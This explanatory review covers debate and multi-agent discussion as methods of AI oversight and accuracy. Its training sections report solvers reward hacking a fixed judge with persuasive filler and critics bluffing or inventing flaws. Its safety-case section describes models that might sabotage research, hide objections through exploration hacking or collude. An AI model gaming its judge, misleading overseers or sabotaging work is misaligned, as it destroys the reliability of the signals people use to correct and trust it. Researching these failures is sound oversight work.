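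A more varied jury may also include a bad member. *RoPoLL* shows that under the standard way of polling model judges, a single corrupted judge can bias the result without limit. It proposes an estimate that tolerates corruption in up to half of the jury. This estimate protects against a few odd judges, but not against a bias that most of the judges share.

### Arguing in a style that exploits a bias

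Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when a debater tries to exploit the judge. They used four detective stories with known solutions. Two models accused different suspects over six speeches. They could interpret the story's evidence but not invent any. The judges hadn't read the story.

In the altered debates, one side used a style aimed at a particular bias. It could play on people's tendency to stick to the first information they hear (*anchoring*), use technical jargon, commit logical fallacies or argue at greater length. This side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the altered side and moved none away from it, so the debates had already been selected for their ability to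 sway judges.

Each of 369 people judged one debate. The altered style shifted verdicts by 8.6 points towards the debater who used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The published breakdowns imply that judges sided with that debater about 58% of the time. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant alone. The experiment therefore shows that the styles have an effect as a group, but not which of them do individually. Because only one debater ever used such a style, it also doesn't show whether an honest debater could cancel the effect by adopting the same style.

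Liu and colleagues asked participants about bias only after they had given their verdicts, to avoid prompting them to look for it. Only 30% of participants (88 people) correctly identified the biased side, and only 11% identified the type of bias. Those who identified the side had chosen it 48% of the time, while the others had chosen it 63% of the time (p = 0.014). Recognising the bias may have protected people from it. But because the questions came after the verdicts, some participants may have called a side biased after already deciding against it.

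Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the rest 46%. Liu and colleagues suggest that directing judges towards such evidence might help, but they haven't tested this.

Speaking order seems to have mattered more than style. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, that side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the same pattern would appear if the first pair were easier to solve. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by preparing every debate in both orders.

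### When the judge knows what the model thinks

The judges in these two experiments didn't know which answer the model would have given if asked directly. A real supervisor often knows that answer, and knows that the model is usually right. *Confirmation bias*, published in July 2025, tested this situation in two experiments with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. The researchers told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Anyone who accepted all of the model's own answers would score 75%.

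In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions after a conversation with the model. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which resembles a one-round debate. They were right 73% of the time, against 69% for those who only had the conversation, but this difference was not significant and neither group was more accurate than the model. The arguments made people less inclined to follow the model and, in an exploratory analysis, improved their accuracy on questions the model had got wrong.

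The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check GPT-4's answers. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, saw GPT-4's answer to each and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. A group of ten other people who did the research without any AI help scored 73%, and the best two of them outperformed all 106 freelancers.

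Doing their own research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened among participants who could earn $15 for each correct answer. The study's researchers attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true claims, and someone who confirms a few of them may come to trust the conclusion too. The same could happen in a debate if the judge knows, or can guess, which side the model favours.

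*Confirmation bias* also gives a less encouraging interpretation of the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have succeeded overall by answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything its supervisor knows.

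The researchers knew of no published test in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern frontier model as the consultant. The more recent experiments described here don't provide one either. Elasky and colleagues found that debate beat open consultancy on some tasks, but their judges were models. Carro and colleagues used human judges but assigned the consultant's answer, and Liu and colleagues had no consultancy condition.

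Open consultancy would probably have been hard to beat on Carro and colleagues' questions. They don't report how often Opus 4.5 would have chosen the true statement on its own, but the five larger models they used as judges were right 85 to 93% of the time before any debate. If Opus 4.5 is about as accurate, people who accepted its answer would have done far better than the 57.6% they reached after hearing both sides.

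## Training models by debate

In nearly all the experiments so far, already trained models debated and researchers counted how often the judge was right. Irving and colleagues had proposed using the judge's verdicts as rewards to train the debaters. This is harder on the judge than an accuracy test, because training can make its rare errors common. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts any solution that calls its result well known, and one solution in a hundred does so. The error hardly affects the judge's measured accuracy. But on hard problems these solutions receive more reward than honest attempts, so training makes the phrase more common, and eventually most solutions may contain it.

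*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper, suggests that strong optimisation will probably find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. A critic trained alongside the solver might do so, because it can earn reward by exposing a trick once the solver starts using it.

As in Irving and colleagues' proposal, the team would use only the solver's first answer after training. The solver's final accuracy therefore matters most, and a fairly poor judge may be good enough. If the judge accepts 60% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, the solver still receives twice as much reward on average for a correct solution. Training goes wrong when the solver finds wrong solutions that the judge accepts as readily as correct ones.

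The team expects each generation of models to judge the training of the next. No program can fully check whether code is easy to maintain, and an attempt at a long task may run to millions of tokens, too many for a person to read in time. People would write the rules of the debate and audit the results. The team worries about faulty rewards mainly because a model rewarded for cheating on one task may become more willing to cheat on others.

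### Learning to argue about stories

The earlier paper *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to debate questions about stories that the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, couldn't read. Before any training, the judge agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time, so the researchers first trained the judge on human verdicts to make it less agreeable.

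At each turn, the debater wrote two versions of its speech. The researchers estimated how confident each version would leave the judge in the debater's side at the end of the debate, and trained the model to prefer the version with the higher estimate. Although the reward didn't use the true answers, the judge was 4 points more accurate on 433 test questions with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before this stage. When the researchers trained a consultant in a similar way, it persuaded the judge in 50% of cases instead of 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

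After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultant appeared to quote less and mostly repeated itself in its second speech. The researchers then showed the speeches to a second judge that wasn't used in training. Debaters that did well with the first judge also did well with the second (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. The consultant had probably learned, at least in part, what worked on the first judge.

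However, the researchers assigned each debater one of two fixed answers, so the experiment could show that debates became more informative, but not that a model trained this way gives better answers of its own.

### Solver and critic in one model

Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The team included Kenton, Siegel and Brown-Cohen, whose earlier work is discussed above. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

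The same model plays both solver and critic, with different instructions. The solver reasons privately and then writes a solution with a final answer. The critic reads the solution and writes a short critique. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. The researchers sample this verdict eight times. If *r* is the share of verdicts for the solver, the solver's reward is *r* and the critic's is 1 − *r*, before any penalties for format or length.

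Suppose six of the eight votes accept the solution. The solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. If another critique of the same solution raises the rejecting votes from two to four, each side gets 0.5. Training then makes the critic more likely to write critiques like the second, and the solver more likely to write solutions that keep their accepting votes despite such critiques. The critic gains nothing by admitting that a solution is correct, unlike the critic in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, where both sides could win.

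The researchers compared this with training on the judge's votes without a critic, and with training that rewarded the solver for matching the true answer. The last method shows roughly how much the model could improve with a perfect reward. In the other two, they used the true answers only for measurement.

### How to see the judge failing

The study measured the judge's reliability with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which compares its verdicts with the truth. The MCC is calculated from four counts: correct solutions accepted (TP), wrong solutions rejected (TN), wrong solutions accepted (FP) and correct solutions rejected (FN).

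MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. For example, suppose a solver writes 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct. Early in training, the judge accepts 60 of the correct ones and 10 of the 30 wrong ones, so its MCC is (60 × 20 − 10 × 10)/2,100, or 0.52. Later, the solver has become more persuasive but no better at mathematics, and the judge accepts 67 correct solutions and 27 wrong ones. The solver's average reward has risen from 0.70 to 0.94, but the judge's MCC has fallen to 0.11.

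The researchers define reward hacking as a fall in MCC during training. MCC also falls if a critic persuades the judge to reject correct solutions, so it can reveal exploitation by either side. It could also fall without hacking, because a better solver may leave only subtle errors that the judge can't catch. A falling MCC is therefore the strongest evidence of hacking when the reward rises and accuracy drops at the same time.

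Without a critic, accuracy on held-out problems rose, peaked and then declined, while the reward kept rising. The solver learned to add text meant to influence the judge's verdict rather than solve the problem, and by 60% of the way through training almost every solution contained such text. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With the critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy levelled off near its peak.

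| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% | 4 |
| True answers | 77.3% | 1 |

Replacing the judge with true answers raised the peak from 72.63% to 77.30%, a gain of 4.67 points. Adding a critic raised it to 74.74%, a gain of 2.11 points, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. This percentage is uncertain, partly because the figure for true answers comes from a single run. If that peak were at the bottom of its published 95% interval, 75.85%, debate would have recovered about 66%. The researchers put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

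They consider the plateau more important than the extra two points. Without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy peaks and stop training there, so a method that peaks and then declines may leave them with a worse model. But the debate runs also learned more slowly than the baseline. They used a quarter of its learning rate, which sets how far the model changes at each step, and only half of each batch for solutions. Slower learning could by itself delay reward hacking, so the critic may not be the only cause of the plateau.

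Some evidence suggests that the debaters had stopped improving and weren't just learning slowly. The researchers matched solvers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. Solvers improved consistently for about the first 40% of the run and critics for the first 25%, with no clear trend afterwards. Accuracy also stopped improving at around the 40% mark.

### What makes a judge easy to exploit

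When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the data, the solver trained on true answers did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones. The difference was smaller for the solver trained on the judge's votes. The researchers suggest that learning to convince the judge carries over more easily because a weakness in the judge may work on every problem, whereas mathematical skill has to fit the problem. A few exploitable problems in a large training set could therefore do widespread damage.

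Two simpler remedies made matters worse. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster reward hacking, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. When the solver was required to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

The researchers also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, which left it rarely able to solve the problems by itself. MCC held up worst without a critic, better with one, and best when the solver could also write a rebuttal. Accuracy followed the same order, and with the rebuttal it nearly matched the normal judge's accuracy with a critique alone. The rebuttal did not help the normal judge in preliminary runs.

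This partly answers a question that Elasky and colleagues left open, whether rebuttals that don't improve a single verdict might still help in training. They can, if the judge is weak enough. However, critics facing the weakened judge often bluffed, including about what the solver had written, and solvers used more emphatic language in their rebuttals.

### Starting from a model told to misbehave

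In another set of runs, the researchers told the solver to give a wrong final answer. Its accuracy started much lower than that of a solver with normal instructions, but training brought its peak close to the normal solver's. At first it jumped to a wrong answer without explanation, but by the end it solved the problems. It stopped following the instruction because doing so reduced its reward.

With the normal judge, this recovery happened with or without a critic, but debate again kept the judge more reliable. With the weakened judge, the researchers also tried telling the critic to steer the judge towards the wrong verdict. Despite training, the critic kept inventing flaws and the judge kept believing it, yet the solver's accuracy improved about as much as when the critic had normal instructions.

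They call this a relatively mild test. An instruction in the prompt is easy to override, and a model that had acquired a harmful aim during earlier training might be much harder to correct. Such a model might also hide its aim, whereas this solver sometimes mentioned in its answer that it was supposed to be wrong.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques. The judge tended to favor the longer text, so the critic soon won on almost every problem and accuracy collapsed. When nearly every solution loses, correct and incorrect solutions both get about zero reward, and the solver has nothing to learn from.

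The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised any excess. All three limits kept training stable, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. They conclude that a hacked judge is probably the default result of debate training unless something restrains the players. But a limit strict enough to stop the critic from winning by length may also stop it from explaining a subtle error, and then the judge will miss the error. (The critic's private reasoning had no limit, so it could still look for flaws at length.)

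The imbalance comes partly from the order of play, because the critic sees the solution and can adapt its attack, while the solver has to write something that will survive any attack. The team accepts some imbalance because it forces solutions to be very convincing. They compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest possible case whether or not the client is guilty, and they would tolerate a critic that lies as long as the solver's answers improve. The real critics fell short of this ideal because, although they pointed out skipped steps and unjustified claims, they also quibbled over the problem's wording and relied on capital letters and bold type. In one version of the instructions, the team told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because confirming a solution earned it no reward.

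Even an honest critic that knows a solution is wrong can have trouble convincing the judge. In a separate experiment, a critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for correct classifications, but it learned only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the frozen judge to the correct verdict.

The choice of mathematics also limits the results, because a persuasive argument may be much harder to tell from a sound one in tasks without clear answers. Under the rules, the judge decided only whether the final answer was correct. The answer may still be right when the critic exposes a false step, so the judge has to check it independently. This removes some of the benefit debate should bring by narrowing a dispute to one step.

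### Does the critic have to be trained?

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares its findings with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. Their solver also became more accurate, but their critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse during training. Accuracy and reward hacking can rise together. If false objections cut the judge's acceptance of correct solutions from 60% to 20%, but also cut its acceptance of wrong ones from 30% to 5%, a correct solution earns four times the expected reward of a wrong one, up from twice, even though the judge now rejects most correct solutions.

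The DeepMind researchers point to the difficulty of the task. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems and judge most solutions before training, which left little useful skill to learn. DeepMind thinks this is why Wells and colleagues limited their model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which made the model artificially weak. DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models, so its solver and critic could both still improve at the task. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the experiments differed in several ways. The word limits may matter as much, because DeepMind's own critic also began exploiting the judge when it had no word limit.

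In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment asked whether training the critic is useful at all. To avoid the cost of training, they used *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes many responses and one is selected by its score. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each. A weaker judge read each solution with each of its critiques and estimated the probability that the solution was correct. The group selected the critique that lowered a solution's probability the most, and the solution whose probability stayed highest under critique.

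For example, solution X might score 0.9 alone and 0.2 after its most damaging critique, while solution Y scores 0.7 alone and 0.6 after its own. Selection picks X without a critic and Y with one. Increasing N strengthens the selection, roughly as more training would.

On ten programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate, and adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy. Allowing a rebuttal improved accuracy further on the programming problems and on visual puzzles, but lowered it on formal proofs. The benefit came from having a critic, since choosing the strongest critique instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference overall and brought no significant gain.

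This seems to conflict with DeepMind's preliminary runs, in which a critic that didn't train alongside the solver was no better than no critic. The methods differ enough that both results could be right. Best-of-N selection starts afresh on each question, so the solver can't learn a trick on one problem and use it on all the others, as DeepMind's solver did. A trained critic may be necessary only against tricks of that kind. Arcadia Alignment's sample was also small, with 28 questions in the main analysis, and they say they can't tell from their results whether optimising the critic helps.

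Adversarial debate may be the wrong setup for some kinds of learning. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives a formal analysis in which setting debaters against each other can be worse than having them cooperate. It also finds that small errors in the judge's feedback can reduce accuracy disproportionately. Training with the DeepMind judge worked even though the judge made many errors, so this worst case need not be typical. However, a critic that learns to cause such errors could push training toward it.

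### From winning debates to safe deployment

A more accurate solver in a mathematics experiment is still far from a model that a company could trust with important work. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at AISI, describes what would be needed to get from one to the other. A *safety case* is a step-by-step argument, based on evidence, that a given system is safe to use for a given purpose. Here the system is a somewhat superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company, and the danger is that it might sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results. It works in an isolated data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends out a paper. The company then resets the data centre.

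The argument has four links:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game, so that neither could do much better by playing differently.
2. Near such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases. (Buhl and colleagues use "honest" to mean giving correct answers.)
3. That share stays small in deployment, because debates about the system's real work continue to train it.
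4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The fourth link depends on simple arithmetic. If the system takes 1,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them are bad, it takes one bad action per run on average. If sabotage requires 20 bad actions, the system is very unlikely to succeed in one run. This reasoning holds only if the runs are isolated, since otherwise bad actions could add up across runs. It also doesn't apply where a single bad action could be disastrous.

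For the first link, DeepMind's matches between earlier and later players suggest that both had stopped improving. But they may have settled on strategies that others would beat, which the matches can't rule out. A model might also cause this deliberately through *exploration hacking*, which means never trying a winning strategy that it doesn't want training to reinforce. For example, a critic could withhold its best objections so that the solver's errors continue to pass. Debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try to win, and two copies of a misaligned model might collude instead. DeepMind's approach is to start with models that aren't misaligned enough to collude. The solver that abandoned its instruction to be wrong is mildly encouraging, but it wasn't trying to resist training. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model has explored properly.

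The experiments bear most directly on the second link. Elasky and colleagues describe their work as a test of one prerequisite for it, whether debate gives a weak judge a more accurate signal than the alternatives. DeepMind showed that training on such a signal can improve the answers, at least in mathematics, though the trained solver still got about a quarter of the problems wrong. Many of these errors probably reflect a lack of ability, since training on true answers left 23% wrong, but a safety case needs a low error rate whatever the cause. The safety case also assumes a game in which both debaters do best by being honest, whereas the critic in DeepMind's game did well by attacking correct solutions.

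None of these experiments tests the third or fourth link. DeepMind drew its training and test problems at random from the same collection, so the solver was never tested on the kind of change that deployment brings. The problems were also mathematical, so a wrong answer did no harm. Buhl and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the argument as a whole was not strong with the techniques then available.

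## Peer discussion: how answers are revised, and whether it beats a vote

Peer discussion is meant to make answers more accurate. A simpler alternative with the same aim is to ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. This is called *self-consistency* or majority voting.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Each of n agents answers the question alone.
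2. Each agent receives the question again, with its own last answer and the last answers of the agents it can see.
3. All agents keep or revise their answers at the same time.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for T rounds.
5. A majority vote on the last answers decides.

If T is 0, this is an ordinary vote. With five agents and two rounds, the agents write 15 answers instead of five and also read one another's.

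Experiments differ in the number of agents (two to ten in the studies below) and in whether the agents are copies of one model. In some, every agent reads all the others' responses. In others, each agent reads only a few, or a central agent reads them all and writes the updated answer. Agents may share their full reasoning, a shortened version or only their answers. An agent that sees only answers can tell how many others agree but has no arguments to check.

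Most experiments stop after a fixed number of rounds. *HCP-MAD* (2026) proposes a rule that takes less compute. Two different models answer first, and the process ends at once if they agree. Otherwise they discuss until they agree, swap answers or reach a deadlock. If they swap answers or deadlock, more agents join and vote.

This line of work goes back to two 2023 papers, one by Du and colleagues and one by Liang and colleagues, which used models that are now several generations old. According to *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), Du and colleagues found that discussion helps most when the first answers are diverse and wrong in different ways, and Liang and colleagues found that models quickly settle on one solution unless something encourages them to diverge. Neither paper compared discussion with alternatives that used the same amount of computation,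 so any gain could have come from the extra answers rather than from the discussion.

### What a vote achieves before anyone speaks

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that at least three are right is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵, or 68.3%, so a majority vote is already 8 points better than a single agent.

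If the agents then read one another's answers and all adopt the majority's, each agent is right 68.3% of the time instead of 60%. The group's vote is still right 68.3% of the time, as it was before the discussion. An experimenter who compared the discussion with a single agent would see a gain of about 8 points, but the first vote had already achieved all of that gain.

Discussion beats the vote only if the wrong majorities it corrects outnumber the right ones it overturns. In this example, 68.3% of majorities start out right and 31.7% wrong. If discussion overturns one in twenty of the right ones, it has to correct about one in nine of the wrong ones to match the vote's accuracy.

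In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) count these changes separately, as *collapses* (right to wrong) and *corrections* (wrong to right). In one test, three copies of the model GLM-4.6 discussed 200 multiple-choice questions. The first vote was right on 152. Discussion then turned 6 of those 152 majorities wrong and 5 of the other 48 right, so accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5%. Wrong majorities were more than twice as likely to be corrected as right ones were to collapse (10% against 4%), but there were too few of them for discussion to raise accuracy. This problem grows as models improve, because better models leave fewer wrong majorities to correct.

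### Discussion as a draw from an urn

Choi and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why discussion might add nothing. In their model, each agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer, which are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. The agent gives each answer with a probability proportional to that answer's count. After each round, it adds one to an answer's count for every agent it saw give that answer.

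For example, an agent with a count of six for the correct answer and four for the wrong one is right 60% of the time. It reads five answers, including its own, from agents with the same beliefs. On average, three of the five are correct, which brings its count for the correct answer to nine out of 15, so its average belief in that answer stays at 60%. Its belief can still change in a single round, rising to 11 out of 15, or 73%, if all five answers are correct and falling to 6 out of 15, or 40%, if all five are wrong.

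A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. The theorem is that an agent's belief in the correct answer is a martingale if that belief always equals the average belief of the agents that the agent reads. This condition holds when identical agents all read one another. The same mathematics describes repeatedly drawing a ball from an urn and returning it with another of the same colour. The mix of colours can drift far, but not in a predictable direction.

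The theorem concerns each agent's expected belief, not the group's final vote. With the numbers above, a vote on the first answers would be right 68.3% of the time, and a vote after one round of discussion would be right 67.5% of the time. After discussion, all the agents have read the same five answers, so they are more likely to be right or wrong together, and their errors cancel less.

The theorem depends on the assumption that every answer counts the same, however good the argument for it, so a valid proof has no more influence than a confident mistake. But discussion is supposed to help because valid proofs persuade more often than mistakes do. The theorem shows what follows if agents only count answers, and whether language models do this is an empirical question. Choi and colleagues tracked their agents' average accuracy over several rounds and found it roughly flat, as the theorem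 predicts.

To make the truth more persuasive, they also had the program keep an agent's answer for the rest of the discussion once it was correct. After five rounds, average accuracy on their tests was 83%, compared with 71% for ordinary discussion and 77% for a plain vote. This method needs an answer key, so the result is only an upper limit on what better persuasion could achieve. Two practical versions, which favoured the majority's answer instead of the correct one, reached about 76%, which was better than ordinary discussion but no better than the vote.

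### When the agents share a misconception

Voting helps only if the correct answer is the one agents give most often. If a common misconception makes each of the five agents right only 40% of the time on some question, their vote is right 31.7% of the time, and adding more agents would lower that figure.

According to *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025), a theoretical framework that Estornell and Liu presented at NeurIPS 2024 shows that discussion can become an "echo chamber", where a majority that shares a misconception suppresses a correct minority. Copies of one model are especially prone to this because they tend to share mistakes.

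A vote on the first answers would get such questions wrong too, so this result doesn't by itself favour voting. But a vote of three to two at least shows the user that the answer is in doubt. If the two dissenters give way during the discussion, the user sees only that all five agents agree.

### Five agents on seven tests

Choi and colleagues compared discussion with voting on seven tests, including arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic and common sense. They used five copies of one small open model at a time. The table gives average accuracy when every agent could read all the others' answers.

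| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Discussion, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Discussion, 3 rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Discussion, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The vote beat discussion for both models, although even two rounds of discussion used three times as many answers. However, Qwen's average depends heavily on 100 arithmetic questions, on which the vote scored 99% and two rounds of discussion scored 76%. Without those questions, Qwen averages 73.2% with the vote and 73.4% with two rounds of discussion, while for Llama the vote stays about 2.5 points ahead.

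Discussion beat voting on some tests. When Choi and colleagues gave the Qwen agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, two rounds of discussion scored 84.2% on medicine, against 82.4% for a vote, a difference of five questions out of 272. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the two methods scored within half a percentage point of each other on both tests they tried.

### The value of a second attempt

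Li and colleagues report the most favourable result for discussion over a first vote. Across 6,525 discussions between three copies of the same model, there were 804 corrections and 251 collapses, so three rounds of discussion raised accuracy by 8.5 points. Nearly all of these discussions used one of three small open models. The agents also wrote 12 answers to each question instead of three, and the extra attempts might have improved their accuracy even if they hadn't read each other's answers.

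In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested this with teams of ten copies of a small model. In the discussion condition, the agents answered alone and then revised twice. Before each revision, an agent saw the other nine answers, each with a stated confidence and up to 140 tokens of reasoning. In a second condition, the agents got the same request to revise but saw only their own previous answer. In a third, they saw reasoning that other agents had written about unrelated problems. Every condition ended with a vote among the ten.

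One test, GSM-Hard, consists of school mathematics problems with their numbers replaced by large, awkward ones. The other, MMLU-Hard, has multiple-choice questions on subjects such as university physics and formal logic.

| Test | Model | Discussion | Revising alone | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
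| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |

Agents that revised alone did better than agents that discussed in all six cases. Even unrelated reasoning did better than discussion in five. A single Qwen agent answering once got only 25.6% on GSM-Hard, so a comparison with one agent would have made discussion look like a great success. Most of that gain came from voting and second attempts. (The instructions limited first answers to four lines, so the agents may also have benefited simply from more room to work.)

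Discussion also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone. On GSM-Hard, the Qwen agents wrote about 2,400 tokens per problem in either condition, but they read 15,812 in discussion and 3,060 when revising alone. With ten agents reading nine answers each, every round involves 90 readings. Providers usually charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes, so the price difference would be smaller than the token difference.

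Only the Qwen result on GSM-Hard comes from a large sample (1,017 problems). The others use 100 questions each, run three times, so most figures have a margin of error of about 5 points. The published p-values may also be too low. For Ministral on MMLU-Hard, the paper reports p = 0.002, but the test it names can't produce a value that small from a net difference of 10 answers out of 300.

Ministral's 20.7% is probably not a fair measure of discussion either. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that a limit of 350 tokens per turn made 82% of Ministral's answers on MMLU-Hard unusable, because the model wrote longer replies when it had peers to respond to and hit the limit before finishing. They raised the limit to 1,024 for MMLU-Hard but kept it at 350 for GSM-Hard. Without the 20.7% row, discussion trails private revision by 2 to 6 points.

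### What three agents gain by breaking ties

Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison and got a different result. They saved three agents' first answers and continued from them twice, once with discussion and once with each agent revising alone. Across 12 settings, discussion was 1.4 to 4.8 points more accurate than private revision.

Li and colleagues counted a tie as a wrong answer, though, and three agents who can't see one another's answers often give three different ones. When they instead gave each tie the expected score of a random pick among the tied answers, discussion ranged from 1.6 points better than voting to 0.4 points worse. Bertalanič and Fortuna's teams had ten voters and broke ties by stated confidence, so they had less to gain from agreement. This probably explains part of the disagreement between the two studies.

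Discussion can still help by breaking ties well. When Li and colleagues tested one of their models, gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting, on 1,324 hard competition mathematics problems, discussion raised the number of correct majorities from 1,155 to 1,226. Corrections exceeded collapses by only 13, so the other 58 came from the 108 problems on which the agents had started without a majority. Picking one of three different answers at random would have got at most 36 of those 108 right, so the agents were doing more than settling on an arbitrary answer.

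There may be cheaper ways to get the same gain, such as letting each agent think for longer. On a set of general multiple-choice questions, discussion raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy at the low setting from 69.2% to 73.3%. At the medium setting, a vote without any discussion scored 74.6%. (Li and colleagues didn't equalise the cost of these two options.)

### A peer's argument against filler

In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, reading about unrelated problems was usually as good as reading about the problem at hand, which raises the question of whether the content of a peer's argument has any effect. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested this with newer models and 50 survey questions on political and social issues. These questions have no correct answers, so the experiment can measure whether agents change their positions but not whether they become more accurate.

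For two of the models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, Qian prepared pairs of inputs that differed only in the latest message, which was either the peer's actual reply or a neutral procedural sentence repeated to about the same length. The model then rated its own earlier statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Qian averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it.

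When the peer had strongly agreed with the model, the argument and the filler had nearly the same effect. After a disagreement in which neither side conceded, the real argument lowered Qwen's rating of its own statement from 6.74 to 5.81, but Inkling's only from 6.97 to 6.84. So an argument can have more effect than an equal amount of filler, but how much more depends on the model.

This rarely changed the answer itself. Agents ended whole discussions with the option they had started with in 92 to 97% of cases. Qian also secretly instructed one agent to oppose the other's main conclusion. The other agent then changed its option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary discussions.

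When agents did change their option, they mostly did so because they had explicitly conceded an objection. In one case, a peer pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the agent had not considered. Qian suggests that this is rare because all the agents receive the same prompt and have much the same knowledge. Keeping one's position on an opinion question is not a failure, but an agent that keeps its option nine times out of ten has little chance to correct a mistake, so discussion between such agents would end up close to the first vote. By contrast, the small models in the accuracy experiments often gave up correct answers, partly because of conformity, which the next section covers.

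### Comparisons at equal cost

A fair test gives the vote as much computation as the discussion. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared a three-round discussion among three small-model agents with a vote over nine independent answers. Discussion beat a single agent by 3.3 points on school mathematics, 6.6 on general knowledge and 5.7 on common-sense questions. It had no advantage over the vote on mathematics or general knowledge, and it lost to the vote by 2.3 points on common-sense questions. The first exchange of answers produced almost all of discussion's benefit. In a separate test with mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one exchange and then stayed flat.

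*Think More or Read More?* (2026) compares voting with discussion at 980 combinations of settings with equal token budgets. Voting did at least as well as discussion in 93% of them, and discussion was significantly better in only 0.5%. The paper suggests that reading peers' answers leaves an agent fewer tokens for its own reasoning. This is a serious loss under a tight budget, but the difference nearly disappears under a generous one.

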